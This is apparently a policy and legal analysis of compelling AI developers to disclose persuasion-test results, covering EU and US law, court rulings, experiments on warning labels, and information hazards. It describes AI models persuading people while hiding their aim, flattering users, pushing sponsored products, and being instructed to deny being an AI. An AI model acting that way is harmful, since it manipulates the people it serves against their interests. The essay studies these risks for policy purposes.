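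In September 2026, federal policy still relied on self-regulation. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact on independent audits and internal controls. The phrase "morally binding" suggests that a company that breaks the pact faces no legal penalty. The same month, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

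### Who would learn about the pension study?

Suppose the pension developer is large enough for all these laws to apply, has signed the European Code, and releases its model in Europe and the United States in mid-December 2026.

The developer should include its study in the Model Report. The study measures a model's general ability to change people's decisions in conversation while hiding its aim. That is close to what the Code singles out, and the Code requires signatories to interpret its list of risks in good faith. The developer might argue to EU regulators that the study concerns a few bank customers and not a large population, but this argument is weak because the ability measured is general.

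California requires the developer to publish a report on the new model, but the developer can leave the study out because it doesn't concern a catastrophic risk. New York requires nothing from the developer until January, and after that it probably won't require anything about this study.

| Who might want to know | What the developer must tell them about the study |
| --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | The results and method, up to 15 business days after release |
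| California and New York authorities | Nothing |
| The public | A high-level summary at most, and only if it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk |
| The bank | A general account of what the model can and can't do, if the bank is in the EU |
| The bank's financial regulator | Nothing |
| The bank's customers | Nothing |

The AI Act entitles businesses that build on a model, such as a European bank, to enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The Act's list of what this information must include covers items such as permitted uses, technical formats and training data, but doesn't mention evaluation results. The bank could complain to the AI Office that its information was inadequate if it had some reason to think the developer had tested how persuasive the model was.

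The AI Office can't simply forward the study either, because the Act requires it to protect confidential business information. If the bank's own regulator asked how well the new model sells expensive funds, the bank would have to run the experiment again.

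## Can a government compel this disclosure?

None of the American AI laws would make the pension developer publish its study. A legislature could pass a law requiring publication, but developers could challenge it in court on two grounds. The First Amendment protects the freedom to stay silent as well as the freedom to speak, so it limits what the government can make a company say. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and a trade secret can be property.

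### How courts test a disclosure law

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him for not saying that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the US Supreme Court sided with Ohio on that point. It held that a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Many lower courts have since accepted other aims for these rules, such as protecting health.

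Most disclosure laws survive this test. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes two that are harder to pass. Intermediate scrutiny, which covers other commercial speech, requires the law to directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. Strict scrutiny, the default for laws that compel non-commercial speech, requires a compelling interest and narrow tailoring, and few laws pass it. A developer fighting a persuasion law would therefore argue that the disclosure is opinion, controversial, or not commercial.

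In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The court refused to apply the lenient test because the notice wasn't about the clinics' own services and because abortion is a controversial topic. But it said it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products. Developers can cite the ruling to argue that a disclosure is too controversial for the lenient test, and states can respond that theirs is the kind of warning or product disclosure the court left alone.

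### Where courts have drawn the line

A year later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a phone notice in *CTIA v. Berkeley*. Shops in Berkeley had to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radio waves than federal guidelines allow. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the court found the notice literally true and saw no "heated political controversy" in it.

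The same court was stricter about glyphosate, a weedkiller. A World Health Organization agency had classed it as probably carcinogenic, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thought it probably wasn't. In 2023 the court rejected California's proposed cancer warning, even in a version that reported both views.

Courts have also disagreed about cigarette warnings. In 2012 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the FDA's graphic warnings, partly because it thought the pictures were meant to provoke emotion rather than inform. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld a later set, also with pictures, as factual and uncontroversial. The Supreme Court declined to revisit the question, as Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

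Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 matter more for AI. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a California law that made large social media companies report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The judges thought a company's existing rules might count as commercial speech, but this law made companies restate those rules in the state's politically loaded categories. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a law that made online businesses write reports assessing whether their services might harm children. The state would have kept those reports confidential, but the court still applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to give opinions on what was harmful.

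The court took a different view of product facts in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug companies that sharply raise a price to report their costs, profits and reasons to the state, which publishes much of the information. Judge Lucy Koh wrote for the majority that the law survived intermediate scrutiny. She distinguished the two 2024 cases because the laws in them forced companies to make subjective political or ideological statements. She also held that Oregon has a substantial interest in reducing information asymmetries in the drug market. Reducing such asymmetries is also the economic argument for disclosing persuasion tests, so the ruling helps any state that wants to require disclosure.

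The Supreme Court may overturn the ruling. PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade association, has asked it to, objecting that the lower court treated correcting information asymmetries as enough by itself to justify compelled disclosure. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). xAI filed a brief supporting the drug companies, arguing that if Oregon wins, a state could demand any information it thinks consumers might find interesting. Morgan (2026) endorses this argument in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, but it overstates the ruling, because Koh accepted that consumer curiosity alone isn't enough.

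### xAI's case against California

xAI is also fighting an AI transparency law directly. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains personal information. xAI sued in December 2025, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues.

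The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of Bernal's reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between models. He was inclined to call them factual and uncontroversial, but he still applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has seldom used the lenient test outside cases about misleading advertising. He said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once both sides have produced evidence about how useful the summaries are.

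xAI appealed. On 18 November 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. It wants the court to confine the lenient test to laws against deception. Sokhansanj thinks that this argument, if it succeeded, would call into question the California and New York laws on catastrophic risk, along with many financial, environmental and safety disclosures. Free-speech advocates aren't all on xAI's side. The Knight Institute, which litigates for free expression, filed a brief on the need for transparency, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

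### Three ways to write the law

Suppose a state wants the public or a regulator to know what the pension developer knows. It might require one of these:

- **A number.** The developer publishes its result on a standard test: "42% of people chose the promoted fund after talking to this model, compared with 20% who read a leaflet."
- **A verdict.** The developer publishes its opinion on whether the model is manipulative.
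- **A filing.** The developer sends its raw results and method to a regulator, which keeps them confidential.

A government probably couldn't compel a developer to give a verdict on whether its model is manipulative. The developer would have to decide where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, which is hard in practice. This looks like the judgement about harm to children that the court refused to let the government compel in the NetChoice case. Making the verdict confidential wouldn't help, since the reports in that case were confidential too.

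The filing is the safest of the three, as long as it asks for facts. Two other federal appeals courts have held that reporting facts to an agency isn't compelled speech in the usual sense. One case was about a tax form for large cash payments and the other about investment managers' holdings. Koh found their approach sounder than presuming that strict scrutiny applies to such reports, but she didn't have to choose, because Oregon's law survived either way. A developer could still object if the form asked it to rate the social harm its model might do.

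A persuasion score falls between the two. A state could make the requirement safer from legal challenge by publishing the score itself. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they collected reached charities, but it said the state could collect and publish the figures. People would then read the score as the state's statement, and the developer wouldn't have to put it in its own system card.

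### Is a persuasion score "uncontroversial"?

A state would argue that the score is a measurement of the developer's own product, like a car's fuel consumption, and that reporting that 42 people in 100 chose a fund requires no opinion about AI. Harrow and Rashkovich (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology*, make a similar case for California's training-data law, arguing that developers write their own disclosures and can add whatever explanation they like. They also point out that a public debate about a product doesn't make every fact about it controversial.

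The developer's best reply is that an accurate score can still mislead. The score depends on how the test is designed, and a model that scores high in an experiment may be far less persuasive in ordinary use. By choosing one test, the state would take a side in a scientific dispute about how persuasive AI is. The court struck down the glyphosate warning even though it accurately described what each agency believed.

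The developer could add that merely asking for the score implies that persuasiveness is a danger. Judge Carlos Bea made a similar point in his partial dissent in the Oregon case. He accepted that the state could demand prices and sales revenue, but thought demanding costs implied that only higher costs could justify a higher price. Koh answered that people know the government chooses the categories on a nutrition label and don't take them as the food company's own views.

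The state has the better argument if the law requires only the result, the comparison and a short description of the test. The glyphosate warning described a cancer risk that most regulators doubted. Reporting what happened in an experiment does not predict harm, and the developer can add that the result may not carry over to ordinary use. The state's case is much weaker if the law requires the word "warning" above the result. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges already treat disclosures that make a product look harmful more sceptically than those that explain how it works.

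The subject of the test matters too. A test on pension funds clearly links the score to a purchase, but a test on immigration would bring in the kind of politics that caused the social media law to fail. A government defending a law meant to protect elections would also have more trouble showing that the score is commercial speech. Lawmakers therefore have a legal reason to concentrate on products that people buy or rely on, which is also where laboratory results are most likely to apply.

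Even a factual score might face intermediate scrutiny, as the training-data summaries did. The state would then have to show that publishing the score does some good. The state has little direct evidence of this, because the British experiment with notices didn't test a score. Courts can accept common sense and studies from elsewhere, but a developer could argue that the confidential filing would provide most of the benefit with less compelled speech.

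### When publishing test results takes property

Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to give the EPA to register its pesticides. When Congress allowed the agency to publish such data and use them to assess competitors' products, Monsanto sued. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the data could be property. Whether disclosure took that property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it handed the data over:

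- Before October 1972 the law didn't promise confidentiality, so disclosure took nothing.
- From then until September 1978 the law promised to protect trade secrets, so disclosing them could be a taking.
- After that the law openly allowed the release of safety data, and Monsanto submitted its studies knowing this, so disclosure again took nothing.

Where there was a taking, Monsanto could claim compensation but couldn't stop the disclosure.

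A persuasion law that covers only future tests is therefore legally safer than one that requires disclosure of past ones. The pension developer ran its study when nothing required publication, so it would have a stronger claim than a developer that tests after the law passes. Sokhansanj sees a similar weakness in AB 2013, which applies to models released as far back as January 2022.

Advance notice may not be enough, though. Monsanto got permission to sell pesticides in return for its data, and in a 2015 case about raisins the Supreme Court stressed that this permission was a valuable government benefit. AI developers don't need a licence to sell their models. In 2002 another federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to tell the state each brand's ingredients, which it could then publish. The Ninth Circuit rejected the drug companies' similar claim in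 the Oregon case, but their lawyers describe that ruling as an exception for a "highly regulated industry" in *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (Kedem, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026). A court that read the ruling that way might not extend it to AI.

### What in a persuasion test is secret?

Information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. The most plausible secrets in a persuasion test are the post-training methods that made the model more persuasive. The developer's instructions to the model might also qualify if they describe an effective way to sell things. But the instructions aren't the developer's secret if the state writes the standard test. Google has already released the materials for its own studies.

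The result is much harder to protect. Competitors can't rebuild a model from the figure 42%, and if the model has been released, they can measure something close to that figure themselves. A result for an unreleased or helpful-only version is easier to protect, since outsiders can't reproduce it.

The developer's real fear may be that customers will leave once they see the score. In a footnote to the Monsanto case, the Supreme Court said that if published data reveal a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the company has lost customers' esteem for the product, not an advantage over competitors. The Court did not consider that loss the taking of a trade secret. The same reasoning should apply if a bank drops a model because it pushes expensive funds. Whether it applies to a high score that the developer had been showing privately to advertising agencies is less clear.

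Companies can still claim far more secrecy than they are entitled to. By May 2020, drug makers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon. By late 2023 the total had passed 10,500, according to PhRMA, and Oregon had never published any of the information. A persuasion law that let developers redact whatever they called a trade secret could end up the same way, unless it barred them from redacting the result, the sample size or the comparison.

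Courts expect some proof when a company sues. Judge Bernal rejected xAI's request and complained of its "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their training-data summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that nobody can comply without revealing secrets.

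### Europe

European law protects free expression, property and the freedom to run a business, but it does not subject compelled speech to strict scrutiny. Courts ask whether a restriction is proportionate to a legitimate aim, and they give lawmakers more discretion in commercial matters. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a requirement that health warnings cover 65% of the front and back of cigarette packs.

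The EU's trade-secrets directive also allows laws that require disclosure in the public interest. In 2020 the Court of Justice let the European Medicines Agency release a drug company's clinical study report, because the company hadn't shown specifically how the release would harm it. A European legislature could therefore require developers to publish persuasion scores with less legal risk than an American legislature would face. The AI Office's reports are now confidential mostly because of the AI Act itself, which the EU can amend.

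## Do warnings protect the people who read them?

A state might argue that a compulsory persuasion score would protect people, because those who know a chatbot can persuade them will be harder to persuade. Nobody seems to have tested this with a score, but researchers have tested other notices. Some roughly halved the chatbot's influence, while others made no detectable difference.

### A warning that halved persuasion

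The most direct evidence comes from Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They wrote a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning didn't describe any particular model or conversation.

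In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The model argued against each participant's initial view, unless that view was near the middle of the scale. Some participants read the general warning beforehand and the rest read nothing. Afterwards, participants answered four questions about housing and chose which of two organisations should receive $100. The warning reduced the shift towards the model's side by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale.

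In the second experiment, 1,216 Americans talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage. This time a third group read both the general warning and a specific one, which told them whether the AI had instructions to make them agree or disagree with the position they were about to discuss. The general warning alone reduced the shift by 3.2 points, and the two warnings together reduced it by 3.5. The first result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the second just met it. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of two or three points between the warnings, so it doesn't show that naming the direction doesn't help.

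Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (plausible range 37% to 59%). The general warning alone reduced it by 46%. The reduction looks smaller in points, averaging about 2. If the warning also halved the effect in the housing experiment, the conversations there moved unwarned people by only about 4 points. But some of that movement may have been people with strong views drifting back towards the middle, which a warning about AI wouldn't prevent, so the warnings may have removed more than half of the actual persuasion.

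Rauchfleisch and Jungherr got a similar reduction in Britain by showing people a notice containing the chatbot's instructions. Participants who saw it argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. The estimated effect was protective on all 60 policy issues. The notice revealed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

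### Labels that made little difference

Telling people that a text comes from an AI protects them much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. This effect differed by 0.1 points between the AI-label and no-label groups, and the study was precise enough to make a difference of more than about 2 points unlikely.

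Some older studies seem to contradict this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. But people can judge an argument less persuasive and still change their minds because of it.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that gap. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them even when they are wrong. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. One group saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For another group, the banner added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

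Both banners made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. Neither reliably changed how right people felt they had been, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. But the data don't quite rule out an influence on people's judgement. The banners could have reduced how right people felt by up to a fifth of a standard deviation, which is more than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

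This is the closest available test of a warning about how a model generally behaves. It is still quite different from a test of disclosing a persuasion score, because the chatbot was telling people what they wanted to hear. People warned that a chatbot flatters its users may have little wish to resist being told they were right.

A warning also had limited effect on shoppers. In the bookshop experiments by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot promoted it without any notice, compared with 55.5% when they got an advance warning and saw "Sponsored" labels. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the researchers had chosen a sample size to detect a gap of about 10 percentage points, so they could have missed a real gap of 6. They also ran the two conditions a few weeks apart in separate studies, which makes the comparison less reliable.

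The shoppers could keep their book or swap it for $1. After the researchers explained the whole experiment, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, even among people who had seen the warning and the labels. Those people knew that some books were sponsored, but may not have realised that the chatbot had been talking down the others.

### What forewarning does

Psychologists tested warnings about persuasion long before chatbots existed. In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) combined experiments in which people were warned that they were about to hear a message against their own views. Across 17 comparisons, warned people moved 0.38 standard deviations less towards the message than unwarned people who heard it. The messages still persuaded warned people a little, compared with people who received neither a message nor a warning.

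Warnings worked about equally well whether they revealed the speaker's intention to persuade, the position the speaker would take, or both. Similarly, Orchinik and Rand did not find a difference between their two warnings. The subject of the message mattered much more. When it affected people directly, such as a new exam at their own university, warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations. On less pressing subjects, the reduction was close to zero. The effect also disappeared when researchers distracted people between the warning and the message. Wood and Quinn conclude that a warning works by prompting people to think of arguments for the view they already hold.

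Many customers have no existing opinion to defend. Someone who has never compared two pension funds, for example, is in a different position from a voter with a view on the minimum wage. The evidence that warnings work is mostly about politics, and the main test with shoppers found no clear effect. It would therefore be risky to assume that a notice would halve the number of customers a bank's chatbot persuades to choose the more expensive fund.

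Holding a strong view doesn't guarantee resistance either. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI discussed conspiracy theories with Americans who believed them. Belief fell by 10.9 points in ordinary conversations and by 9.1 points among people told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The experiment could reliably detect a difference only if the warning removed more than half of the AI's effect, so the warning may have weakened the AI's influence somewhat.

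| What people learned | Result |
| --- | --- |
| An AI wrote the message (Gallegos and colleagues) | No detectable difference in support for the policy |
| The chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Less trust, no reliable change in judgement |
| The chatbot will promote some products (Salvi and colleagues) | 55.5% chose a promoted book, against 61.2%; not significant |
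| This AI will try to change your mind about a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues) | Belief fell 9.1 points, against 10.9; not significant |
| Someone can tell an AI to persuade you (Orchinik and Rand) | 46% less change in political views |
| This chatbot's aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Views shifted 6.3 points, against 12.6 |

### Can disclosure make the adviser worse?

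A warning could do harm if it changes how the adviser behaves. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with jars of coins in their 2005 paper *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. One person had to guess how much money a jar held after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for an accurate guess. An adviser who had examined the jar closely sent a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Only some of the guessers working with advisers paid for high guesses knew about that incentive.

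Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about their incentive, and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to cancel the exaggeration. Their final guesses averaged about $18, compared with $17 when the conflict was secret. Their guesses were also less accurate, so disclosure cost them money and earned the advisers more.

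Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say, and that advisers may also feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning.

More encouragingly, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led many to avoid it. The coin advisers had no such choice, but a bank does. It may prefer not to promote the expensive fund if it has to tell customers it is doing so.

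The company that writes a language model's instructions could respond to a warning much as the advisers did, even though the model itself probably doesn't feel licensed to mislead people. In the bookshop, the labels hardly changed the models' sales tactics, although the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately didn't tell their chatbot which notice each person had seen. A company could tell its chatbot, and try different scripts until one worked on warned customers. Warnings may therefore protect people less from a company that adapts than they did in the British experiment.

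### The antidepressant warning

A warning can also discourage people from using something that would help them. The best-known dispute about this concerns antidepressants for young people. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning that these drugs increased the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and teenagers. In the trials, about 4% of participants on the drugs had such thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, and none died by suicide. The agency later extended the warning to adults under 25.

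In a 2014 study in the *BMJ*, Christine Lu and colleagues used records from 11 American health plans covering millions of people to compare what happened after the warnings with projections of earlier trends. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the projection among adolescents, 24% below it among young adults, and 14.5% below it among older adults, whom the warning didn't cover. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a sign of suicide attempts, were about 22% above the projection for adolescents and 34% above it for young adults. Deaths by suicide didn't change significantly.

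Stephen Soumerai, who also worked on that study, led a systematic review in *Health Affairs* in 2024. It found 34 studies of the warnings' effects, of which 11 met its standards for research design. Soumerai and his colleagues concluded that the warnings had reduced care for depression and had been followed by more poisonings and suicides among young people. They emphasised that the trends changed abruptly and that the better studies consistently agreed.

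Critics reject the claim that the warning caused suicide attempts. Catherine Barber and colleagues argued in response to the 2014 study that drug poisonings are a poor measure of attempts, since they include accidents and leave out other methods. They added that other data showed no such rise. The whole country also received the warning at once, amid heavy news coverage, so researchers have no comparable group of young Americans who didn't hear it. Other changes in those years could have affected the trends.

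The fall in prescriptions was large and quick, so it is easier to attribute to the warning than the rise in poisonings is. But taking fewer antidepressants isn't harmful in itself. In the reanalysis of Study 329, paroxetine worked no better than placebo for teenagers. Whether the warning did more harm than good depends on how many patients gave up a treatment that would have helped them, which can't be determined from the health plans' records.

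Experimental evidence is mixed on whether chatbot warnings would have the same side effect. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, but the labels about flattery made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. A label could therefore lead someone to give up a useful service without having protected them while they used it.

These studies can't show how many people a warning would scare away, because the researchers paid participants to have the conversation. In the British experiment, 1,025 people reached a screen with a notice, and only five left the study while it was displayed. A smoker who sees a warning on a free quit-smoking app can close the app without losing a payment.

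### Do people read warnings?

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that most compulsory disclosure fails because people face more notices than they could ever read. Each notice may be too long or too technical for its audience, and even a short one is one of hundreds. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure seems cheap and few people oppose it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would abandon much of it, and they think people usually want advice rather than data.

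There is good evidence that people ignore long documents. Yannis Bakos and colleagues tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. An even smaller share of a bank's customers would probably read about a persuasion test on page 140 of a system card.

A short notice at the start of a conversation is harder to miss. In the British experiment, people had to stay on the notice for at least ten seconds, and 97.8% of those who saw only the AI label remembered it afterwards. But a ten-second wait before every conversation would soon annoy an app's users. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disclosure by Design* that on-screen labels lose their effect as people get used to them. None of the chatbot experiments on persuasive intent tested how people respond to a warning after seeing it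 many times.

Warnings are also hard to time. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot waited for a natural opening before it argued about basic income. A warning on the first day would have been weeks old by then, and a warning in every conversation would nearly always have been irrelevant.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique is weaker when a disclosure changes what companies do. After the United States began requiring food labels to list trans fats in 2006, manufacturers removed much of the trans fat from their products, which helped even shoppers who never read a label. A notice such as "our chatbot has instructions to recommend our most expensive fund" might work the same way, because few banks would want to display it.

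### What would a published score do?

A public score might make a persuasive model seem more authoritative, or make people distrust the model when it is right. Nobody seems to have tested either effect, so the evidence is only indirect.

Wood and Quinn's review gives some reason to worry that a warning could add to a speaker's authority. In 20 comparisons, researchers measured people's views after a warning but before the message, and found that people had already moved towards the speaker's position. They moved further when they heard that previous audiences had found the message persuasive, which is roughly the information a persuasion score gives. Wood and Quinn suggest that people give in early so that they won't feel gullible later.

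This early agreement largely disappeared if the researchers cancelled the message, and once people had heard the message, its reputation for being persuasive made no reliable difference. Many of these studies also described the speaker as an expert, which may explain part of the effect. A score therefore probably wouldn't give a model much lasting authority, although it could influence a customer who decides straight away.

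Distrust may be the bigger problem, because a model can score highly by being right. Costello and colleagues changed their chatbot's behaviour in several ways, but only stopping it from using evidence or reasoned argument substantially weakened its effect on conspiracy beliefs. Belief then fell by just 3.8 points. A user who took a high score as a danger sign might avoid the model best able to correct a false belief. But the user couldn't tell from the score whether the model's facts were accurate. In the British institute's experiments, telling a model to rely on facts made it more persuasive but less accurate.

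In three experiments from the same research, with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with about 2 more points of belief change. The AI still reduced belief by more than 10 points among people with fairly low trust. So if a score made people a little more suspicious, accurate corrections would probably lose some of their effect but not most of it. This estimate is rough because people who distrust AI may differ from others in ways that also affect how they respond to evidence.

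### The conversation or the model?

The evidence favours a short warning about persuasive intent, shown just before the conversation. The warnings that clearly worked told people that someone might be using the chatbot to change their minds. Warnings about a model's general character have less support. In the one direct comparison, a warning about intent alone did about as well as one that also named the chatbot's goal.

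The specific notice still has a practical advantage, because a company can limit it to cases where there is something to disclose. Suppose a bank's chatbot changes the decisions of 1,000 customers. It gives 900 of them accurate information that leads them to a cheaper fund, and it follows instructions to sell the other 100 an expensive one. Suppose either warning would halve the number of customers the chatbot sways. A general warning shown to everybody would save 50 customers from the expensive fund, but 450 would miss out on the cheaper one. A specific notice shown only to the 100 would save the same 50 without affecting the rest. People would also see it less often, so they might take longer to start ignoring it.

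However, the specific notice appears only if the bank discloses its instructions. If the bank hides them, only a general warning gives the 100 customers any protection. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures of intent to be legally binding and open to audit.

Gausen and colleagues address a similar problem with AI labels, which a deployer can leave off. They propose that developers train models to admit to being an AI whenever a user asks. In their tests, models often did so under ordinary instructions, but instructions to deny it could suppress the answer almost completely. Developers could try to train models to answer truthfully when a customer asks "Has anyone told you to sell me this?", but a dishonest deployer might suppress that answer too.

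## Who should be told what?

A law meant to protect people from manipulation could help manipulators if it makes developers publish persuasion scores. Fraudsters and propagandists could use the scores to choose a model, and use published methods to make it as persuasive as possible. Developers might also start competing for the highest score.

### What a manipulator could learn

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a powerful option, even a public one, because someone planning harm has too many options to search through and might otherwise miss it. The exact instructions that made a model most persuasive would be a data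 hazard, and a ranking of models by persuasiveness would be an attention hazard. Bostrom lists ways information can do harm but doesn't estimate how common the harms are or weigh them against the benefits.

Keeping persuasiveness scores secret would handicap honest buyers more than criminals. Fraudsters can already read rankings, such as the comparison of seven models by Chen and colleagues, or try two models on real victims and count how many pay. A bank can't ethically run that experiment on its customers. Criminals also need a model that will cooperate, so they may prefer a less persuasive one that never refuses.

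An official score might still help an amateur choose a more persuasive model. Suppose a fraudster's chatbot texts 100,000 people and 1.7% of them reply, the rate in one American campaign in 2026. If the fraudster switches from a model that persuades 10% of those who reply to one that persuades 12%, the number of victims rises from 170 to 204. Publishing the score would be responsible for the 34 extra victims only if the fraudster wouldn't have found the better model without it.

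The word "method" can mean how a developer measures persuasion or how it makes a model more persuasive. Google DeepMind has already released everything needed to repeat its human studies, as King announced, and those materials are mainly useful for measuring. Akbulut and colleagues also published which tactics were associated with more change in people's minds, including maligning outsiders and making people doubt their surroundings. This gives a propagandist little help, because the tactics are old and the correlations don't show that the tactics caused the change.

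New ways of making a model more persuasive are a better candidate for secrecy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that, for dangerous abilities in general, methods for drawing out more of an ability may be more sensitive to share than methods for testing it. Some methods for increasing persuasiveness are public too. Hackenburg and colleagues described how they made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. But a developer may have found a better training method, and outsiders can interpret the developer's test results without knowing that method.

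The fear of a race between developers is harder to assess, because nobody has seen how developers respond when a regulator publishes persuasion scores. Some customers want persuasive models, so a developer might advertise a high score. But it can already show that score to an advertising agency in private, where nobody else can object. A regulator could also publish how accurate each model's claims were. A developer that raised its persuasion score by making its model less truthful would then have to advertise both figures.

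Developers have a reason to exaggerate these dangers, since they can more easily withhold an embarrassing score if they call it hazardous. Bostrom himself notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He adds that when partial information causes the harm, the best response may be to give people more.

### Four kinds of reader

A law could avoid most of the misuse problem by giving different information to different people.

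A regulator needs the most detail because it can order another test, restrict a model or warn the banks it supervises. It needs every result, the full method and the exact instructions, but not participants' names or a copy of the model, which it can test on the developer's servers. Kolt and colleagues favour government bodies that can keep the information secure, understand it, act on it and remain impartial. They would also let developers send sensitive findings only to certain agencies. For example, the pension results could go to a financial regulator and results on voting to an election authority.

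A deployer, such as the bank, can choose another model, change the instructions it gives the model, or check what its chatbot sells. It needs results from tasks like its own, a description of the conditions that made the model most persuasive, and notice when the model changes. It shouldn't get the instructions that led the model to sell the most expensive funds, because a bank that profits from those funds might use those instructions.

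To find mistakes, qualified researchers need the data with names removed, the full instructions and sometimes access to the helpful-only version of the model. They should agree not to pass these on. They don't need the developer's training methods unless they are studying the training itself. Even careful teams make mistakes. Akbulut and colleagues had to correct their published findings on which tactics work after discovering an error in how they had filtered the data. A confidentiality agreement shouldn't let a developer stop researchers from reporting an error like that.

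Members of the public can compare companies, complain to a regulator or stop using a product, so they need the results for each topic, the comparison group's results, the threshold and enough of the method to interpret them. They shouldn't get results broken down by age, illness or loneliness, which would help a fraudster choose targets. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) similarly proposes giving auditors and agencies demographic data that the public doesn't see. Someone about to talk to a chatbot probably needs a notice of its aim more than a persuasiveness score, since such a notice halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

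### Proposals for tiered reporting

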